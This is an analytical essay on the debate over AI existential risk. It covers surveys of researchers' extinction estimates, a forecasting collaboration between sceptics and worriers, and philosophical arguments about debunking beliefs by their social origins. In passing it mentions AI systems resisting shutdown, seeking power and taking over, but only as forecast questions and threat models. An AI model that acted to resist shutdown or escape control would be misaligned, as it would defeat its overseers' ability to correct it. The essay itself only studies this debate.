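The complaint is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, found that some experts worried that stories about superintelligence drew attention from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial.

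*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT caused the investment and the speed of development then caused the fear, which is a simpler explanation than the critics' claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the investment drew attention from present harms. The paper accepts that distraction is possible when people talk only about future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

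Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect ordinary people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years,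 and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values in brackets. Each p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines had none, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

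| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the experiments' best evidence for distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

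This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. But five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and ratings don't make people choose between harms. Someone can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee that uses its only hearing of the month on extinction can't also use it on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two studies, which do force a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

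The participants were also not lawmakers or grant-makers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy described something similar in Washington, telling the Washington Post (in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that money from the opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

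Researchers could test her claim by counting hearings, bills and enforcement actions on present harms before and after a surge of warnings, such as those of May 2023 and September 2026. They could do the same for grants, but they would need to know where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to AI safety out of concern about extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets, in which case research on biased algorithms has lost nothing. The federal budget has so far had little money to divert. The centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

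## What surveys show about who believes what

Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI's immediate harms were more likely than human extinction. Similarly, only about 3% of AI researchers name existential risk when asked what worries them most. But in a different survey, half of the researchers put the probability of such a catastrophe at 10% or more. One person could easily give both answers, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about other harms.

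### The main results

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley where Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, her team surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and half of those who answered the main extinction question put the chance at 5% or more. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the newer answers in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report on them, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10%.

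For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let researchers describe their biggest worry in their own words. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 experts how far they agreed with nine statements. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of the American public. The table also includes the two sides of a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

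| Group | When | Question | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2,778 in all, 1,321 on this question) | October 2023 | Probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (1,580 in all) | December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI researchers (4,260 in all, 3,718 on this question) | June and July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | None | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% |
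| AI experts (111) | Published January 2025 | Agree or disagree: "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | None | 77% agree |
| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | To 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Worried experts (11) | April and May 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from | To 2100 | Median 20% |
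| Sceptics, mostly forecasters (11) | April and May 2023 | The same | To 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| American adults (1,770) | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | None | 53% say somewhat or very likely |

Between 2023 and 2024 the researchers' median doubled, but their mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents already put the chance at around 10% or higher, depending on the wording, according to a passage from the paper that IFLScience quotes. In the later survey, 51% gave at least 10%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority is very worried, with 26% giving at least 25%. IFLScience calls the 5% figure a mean, but the survey's actual mean was more than three times as high.

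The December 2024 answers are also old for this subject, since they predate the Hugging Face attack by a year and a half. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their research. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These answers aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether the median has moved since 2024.

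### How wording changes the answers

The UCL question shows which worry people put first, but not how much they fear everything else. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and is almost certain that it will spread misinformation, may well write "misinformation" if a survey allows only one worry. The same researcher could also be among the 87% of UCL's respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

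UCL's 3% also depends on the roughly 50 categories the team created when it sorted the answers by hand. Existential risk was one category, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate ones. Together the five add up to 12%, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some answers were vague. The team could combine other categories too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues are therefore right that researchers worry mostly about what people do with AI, but the 3% understates how many worry about losing control of it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*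 that the figure "doesn't tell the full story".

Asking for a probability can have the opposite effect, because it brings up an outcome that many people would not have mentioned. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One covered any catastrophe caused by AI, another only those caused by people's inability to control it, and the third only those within 100 years. A catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a specific way things could go wrong.

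Answers about timing are even less consistent. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them should take 56 years longer. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't fully understand the gap either.

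Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts discusses a more extreme example, from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. One group of respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole percentage, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. She also knows of no other study that has found the effect. Her reply makes it unlikely that most people who say 5% mean one in a million, but the experiment suggests that people without a settled estimate are influenced by how the question is asked.

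Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Grace concedes that her question combines extinction with disempowerment, and that many respondents may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In an online discussion of the leaders' survey, a safety researcher gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which works out to roughly a 9% chance of extinction.

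Estimates are much higher for AI disasters less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median estimate of 70%. They made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 project, so their low estimates of extinction risk don't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

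People can agree with statements that seem to conflict. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A journalist could cite either result alone to show that experts are alarmed or that many of them aren't.

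### The dispute over AI Impacts

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see funding for careful analysis of each risk.

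Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because its questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. In her later reply to critics, she added that people used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about it, a claim that even rough guesses can disprove. She also noted that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

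Dietterich's criticism fits some of the questions better than others. One question asks how good or bad it would be to have machines that outperform people at everything, which assumes that such machines will exist. The three versions of the extinction question don't assume this, so a respondent who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%. But Dietterich's wider point is correct. The survey collects opinions without asking for reasons, and Grace herself says the forecasts are unreliable and should lead to more careful study.

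His refusal also shows how a survey can lose sceptics. Grace says few people can have declined for this reason, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. She also checked the respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is strong evidence that people with a special interest in AI risk didn't produce that result. But 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never answered, and nobody knows exactly what they think.

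AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspect that this explains the survey's questions about extinction. Grace noted that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against AI causing extinction. In her reply to critics, she says that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money also goes on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative. It would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the survey to please its funders.

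That is persuasive about the answers, but donors who worry about extinction will naturally support a survey that asks about it. Other surveys raise similar concerns. A fellowship in AI safety supported Field, and Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. The UCL team, which works at a centre for responsible innovation, criticises AI safety research in its paper for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. All of these researchers asked questions that suited their interests, but they published the wording, so readers can take that into account.

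Grace and the UCL team also disagree about how the response rates of the two large surveys compare. Grace contrasts her 15% in 2023 with 4% for UCL, while UCL reports 7.6%. UCL invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The 7.6% counts everyone who started, and the 4% counts only the responses that UCL analysed. The share of invited people who finished was 5.3% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. The AI Impacts rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey.

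### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether a long discussion would bring sceptics and worriers closer together. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worriers were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31.

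They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than the AI Impacts question. For example, it excludes a world in which AI ruled over billions of prosperous people.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Six of the worriers lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the increased attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The median sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

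The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. But the participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

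An example shows how a good crux could make so little difference. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic will move to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, to 0.4%. The event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave it far below the worriers' 20%.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worriers 40% to a broader set of disasters, which included a large fall in population or in human wellbeing. They traced their disagreement about this century to four questions:

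- How soon will AI far surpass people in every relevant field?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing every human remain difficult even for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

These reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worriers started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. The worriers also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use in forecasting.

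The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their continued disagreement isn't very surprising. People who haven't made up their minds might respond differently. The sceptics also didn't think their own estimates were reassuring. One of them said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policies.

### Where public arguments separate

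In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reach a similar conclusion without bringing opponents together. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI in 493 episodes between 2018 and 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined their work. The models also filled in premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted, and labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement.

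Yann LeCun predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and argues that these assistants will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance if they failed. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

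The models then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, in 9,182 pairs. In each pair that conflicted, the models looked for "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
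|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests mention many current facts but dispute relatively few of them. They mostly disagree about how AI will develop and what effects it will have. The debate about jobs follows the same pattern, and forecasts make up nearly half of its root disagreements. Values and definitions matter more in the debate about whether an AI companion can provide a real relationship.

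One podcast's guests do not represent everyone who argues about AI, and what they say in public may differ from what they think. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this check did not cover the later comparison of opponents. The low share for values may also depend on the subject. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable to cure diseases. If they argue only about whether the danger is real, that difference may never come up.

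### Selection, knowledge or starting assumptions?

Selection surely explains part of the gap between safety leaders and other researchers. A similar gap appeared at the Harvard event, where the organisers adapted their question from AI Impacts: the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. But the Harvard question also specified "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

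Interviews can also draw on unrepresentative samples. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented.

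Ordinary AI researchers are a self-selected group too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of them may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to kill everyone, or to achieve little, may never enter the field. Selection may therefore bias the researchers' 10% estimate as well as the safety leaders' 25%.

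Field prefers the explanation that some experts may be sceptical of catastrophic risks because they don't know the research. He found that 63% of the experts he surveyed had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means the tendency of systems to seek power whatever their goals, which MIRI warns about. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

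The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is only −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, although Field calls the relationship strong. His sample included ten safety researchers who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. They may have learned the terms because they were already worried.

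Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave participants either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The adversarial collaboration is better evidence that knowledge isn't enough to change people's minds, since the sceptics studied the subject for a median of 80 hours and barely changed their estimates of the risk. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of researchers who hadn't. Arguments may have more effect on novices, like those at Harvard who raised their estimates after one evening.

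Differences in starting assumptions are the explanation that best fits the results of the collaboration and the podcast study. Field found two corresponding clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others see it as something that will develop drives of its own. At UCL, 5% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

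But people may start out seeing AI as a tool because they have spent years building such tools, or as an agent because their friends talk about it that way. In the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because trusted people changing their minds would signal surprising new information, though it could also reflect social pressure. The three explanations can therefore overlap.

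Better data could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask every group the same question in the same month, with separate answers for extinction and disempowerment, to remove differences caused by wording and dates. They could also pay some of the people who ignored the first invitation much more than $50, as Grace suggests, and see whether their answers differ. To separate selection from learning, they could compare applicants whom MATS narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should start with similar views, so if their estimates were far apart two years later, the programme or the jobs it led to would be the likely cause.

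Testing whether starting assumptions matter would take longer. Before reading anything, participants could give probabilities for the four questions that divided the 2023 groups and say how much particular events would change them. When one of those events happened, researchers could check whether sceptics and worriers changed their odds by the same factor. If they did, the remaining gap would come from their different starting points. If the same event alarmed one group and reassured the other, the groups would also disagree about what counts as evidence.

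## What the social origin of a belief says about its truth

In much of the quarrel about AI, each side explains how the other came to be wrong. Investors point to the Berkeley forums where people learn to fear AI, critics point to companies that gain from the fear, and safety researchers point to the money that depends on optimism. Some of these explanations are correct. But everyone's starting assumptions have social origins, including those of people who turn out to be right.

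### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of its content. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow the Nazis. The question was irrelevant, because the evidence that smoking kills would be just as good if the Nazi party had never existed.

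Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) uses a cat to illustrate the textbook view that a belief's origin doesn't affect whether it is true. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it's there is true, whether the believer saw it, imagined it or had a blow to the head. By the same reasoning, whether a superhuman AI would escape human control doesn't depend on what first made Eliezer Yudkowsky worry about it.

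People often assume that a belief is false and then explain why anyone holds it. C. S. Lewis called this fallacy "Bulverism", after Ezekiel Bulver, its imaginary inventor. A good example is the essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that set aside whether people who predict extinction might be right and asked why they predict it.

Boudry nevertheless thinks the textbooks go too far. At a séance, several people rest their hands on a glass, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages supposedly from the dead. Psychologists have found that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing, and together these can steer the glass. Anyone who believed in the spirit because the glass moved no longer has that reason to believe in it. Boudry thinks a belief's origin stops mattering only when there is rock-solid independent evidence for the belief, as there is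 for smoking. He borrows the philosopher Guy Kahane's term "off-track" for a process that produces beliefs without responding to the truth. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief came from such a process and is therefore unjustified.

A reader commented under the essay that Boudry had conflated two questions, whether a claim is true and whether someone has good reason to believe it. That seems right. The reader also imagined a dispute in which a clever person could build an equally strong case for either side, but everyone who bothers to build one already favours the same side. The bias would not make their arguments wrong, but an outsider could not judge who was right from the number of arguments or their polish. Nuño Sempere makes a similar complaint about the large stock of arguments for AI catastrophe.

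Klement is more cautious than Boudry about what debunking can achieve. A magic eight-ball is a toy that answers yes or no at random, so about half its answers are correct. Learning that a friend formed a belief by consulting one removes the friend's justification for the belief, but it doesn't make the belief likely to be false. The source would make the belief likely to be false only if it were "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

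Most people who learn about the muscle movements at the séance conclude that there was no ghost because they already thought ghosts were very unlikely. The explanation only returns them to that earlier view, so the séance is not the counterexample it seems to be. With AI, people disagree about how unlikely catastrophe was before anyone warned of it.

Klement also describes a kind of argument that is open to debunking, in which someone concludes that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. A student might argue, for instance, that so many people accepted the Gospels because the events in them really happened. A critic may fairly answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief just as well. This shows that the student's argument fails, not that Christianity is false.

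Many people take Jacob Coxon's resignation as evidence that AI is dangerous. They reason that if someone who helped build these systems is frightened, the best explanation is that the systems are frightening. One can fairly reply that Coxon worked among people who had talked about extinction for years, and that the fear may have come from them. But MIRI's argument that a system with almost any goal would seek resources doesn't depend on who believes it, so describing MIRI's social life can't rebut it.

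The rationalists have discussed this problem themselves. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the Sequences, the collection that shaped their community, asks what could make a belief reliable if not the process that caused it. People trusted the chess computer Deep Blue's moves, even those they couldn't judge, because they understood how the program searched. The comparison sets a demanding standard for p(doom). Deep Blue also had a record of games, but nobody who estimates the chance of extinction has a record of getting it right.

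### Oxford, Harvard and Berkeley

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to do his graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. The distinction separates statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and he found this "disturbing", since going to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

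A safety researcher who accepted a fellowship in Berkeley could have the same worry, as could an engineer who joined a start-up backed by Andreessen's firm. Each might now hold the other's opinions if a different job offer had come first.

Saying that someone believes something "because" of a particular cause can leave unclear whether that cause is also a good reason for the belief. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, testing AI for three years may give someone a good reason to fear it, while having flatmates who fear it is a much weaker reason. A good social explanation has to establish which kind of cause contributed most to the belief.

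Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to say when a worry like Cohen's should change someone's mind. If every irrelevant influence made a belief irrational, people would have to give up almost everything they think about politics, religion and morality. But if no such influence did, someone who learned that a hypnotist had planted a belief could rationally keep it.

Her main example is an invented experiment. A participant watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The participant finds the data compelling and gets a puppy for their grandmother. The experimenters then email to say that half of the participants saw hidden cues in the video that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data, and that everyone in that half accepted it. The experimenters won't say who was in which group.

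The participant can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe it does, so luckily I wasn't in the group they manipulated." That would use the suspect belief as evidence for itself. The participant needs to estimate the chance of a mistake without relying on the belief or the data behind it, knowing only that there was a 50% chance of manipulation. Somebody could in theory have manipulated the experimenter too, but the experimenter has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

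Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects a stricter rule, under which they would need independent proof that they are reliable before believing anything. Nobody could satisfy that rule, because nobody can independently prove that they aren't a brain in a vat.

White suspects that worries like Cohen's are about disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova answers that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring. For the same reason, a laboratory where everyone agrees about AI is no less likely to be wrong than one where people argue.

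By her rule, Cohen probably should have lost some confidence. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, yet at least one of them was evidently leading its students to a false conclusion. He would have had less reason to doubt his view if he had known that Harvard's leading critic of the distinction was charismatic and Oxford's leading defender was dull, because Harvard students would have been more likely to follow their teacher.

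The rule excludes some popular arguments about AI. An optimist can't dismiss the safety community as biased because it believes in an absurd danger, nor can a pessimist dismiss optimists as being in denial about an obvious one, since both arguments assume the point in dispute. The rule allows the criticism that Navaie found no independent replication or outside audit in ten alignment papers, or that estimates in the Bay Area may reflect selection and deference, because these would be reasons for caution whether AI was deadly or harmless. An investor's stake in AI companies is a similar reason to discount the investor's confidence.

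None of this determines how far anyone should revise their beliefs. Vavova thinks nothing general can be said, because it depends on how strong the influence was and in which direction it pushed. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence makes people uneasy about a belief without justifying giving it up. They may still have good reason to do something about their unease. A researcher about to move to Berkeley could write down a p(doom) and the reasons for it, and later check whether any change came from new evidence or from new friends.

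### Explaining true and false beliefs alike

People can easily explain their opponents' beliefs by social circumstances and their own by the evidence. The sociologist David Bloor tried to forbid this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) with four rules for studying scientific knowledge, which are quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. Under these rules, sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should be impartial, explaining true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. They should be symmetrical, meaning that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". And they should apply the first three rules to sociology too.

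Anyone who traces Yudkowsky's fear to a 1990s mailing list should therefore also trace Andreessen's confidence to his career in start-ups, and the critics' scepticism to the university departments and journals that reward it. Bloor's last rule requires people who explain beliefs this way to apply the same method to their own. For example, the scholars who described AI safety as a closed community published their findings in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers.

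Bloor's rule of symmetry is about how to explain beliefs and doesn't imply that they are all equally likely to be true. His first rule also allows for causes other than social ones. Some philosophers object that if the same types of cause explain every belief, they can't explain why one person came to hold a belief and another came to hold its opposite. This is a real problem for sociologists who leave evidence out of their explanations, but it is less serious for those who treat experiments, salaries and friends as causes that can all act on the same person.

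If true beliefs also have social causes, finding such a cause isn't enough to discredit a belief. A sceptic has to show that the social causes would probably have produced the belief even if it were false.

### How much a warning should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that advanced AI is a danger to human survival, and then learns that many of the people who build it are warning about it. The listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the warnings.

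If builders would warn with 90% probability when the danger was real and 10% when it wasn't, the ratio is 9. A warning then brings the odds to 9 to 9, raising the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%. If the listener learns that industry culture makes warnings 60% likely even without danger, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate rises only from 10% to about 14%. If the culture makes warnings 90% likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. The table also shows what the estimate should be if the builders had stayed silent.

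| Warnings if the danger is real | Warnings if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after warnings | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A completely successful debunking returns the listener to the starting estimate of 10%, not to zero, because warnings that a culture produces regardless of the facts aren't evidence for or against the risk.

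A critic who wanted to push the listener's estimate below 10% would have to show that warnings are more common when the danger isn't real. If warnings were 60% likely with a real danger and 90% likely without one, hearing them should lower the estimate to about 7%. This could happen if people who discovered a real danger tended to keep it secret, or if companies advertised only dangers they knew to be imaginary. The second possibility looks unlikely, given the evidence that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

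How much debunking should change someone's estimate also depends on how they reached it. Someone who reached 50% by trusting the warnings should drop to 14% on learning about the culture, but someone who got there by working through the technical arguments need not change their estimate unless the same culture also distorted their judgement of those arguments.

A listener who took the starting estimate of 10% from a podcast about AI safety would be counting the same people's views twice. The estimate should come from something else, such as how often new technologies have caused disasters or what happened to other species when humans arrived. The sceptics and worriers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project disagreed over which of these comparisons to use, and debunking can't show which is right.

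The middle row of the table seems closest to the truth for warnings from the safety community, though nobody has measured the 60%. The fear is older than the technology, the community selects people who share it, and members often rely on one another's judgement. Such a group would surely have produced some warnings whatever the facts were. The sacrifice Coxon made by resigning is good evidence that he was sincere, but his colleagues' influence could still have led him to a mistaken belief.

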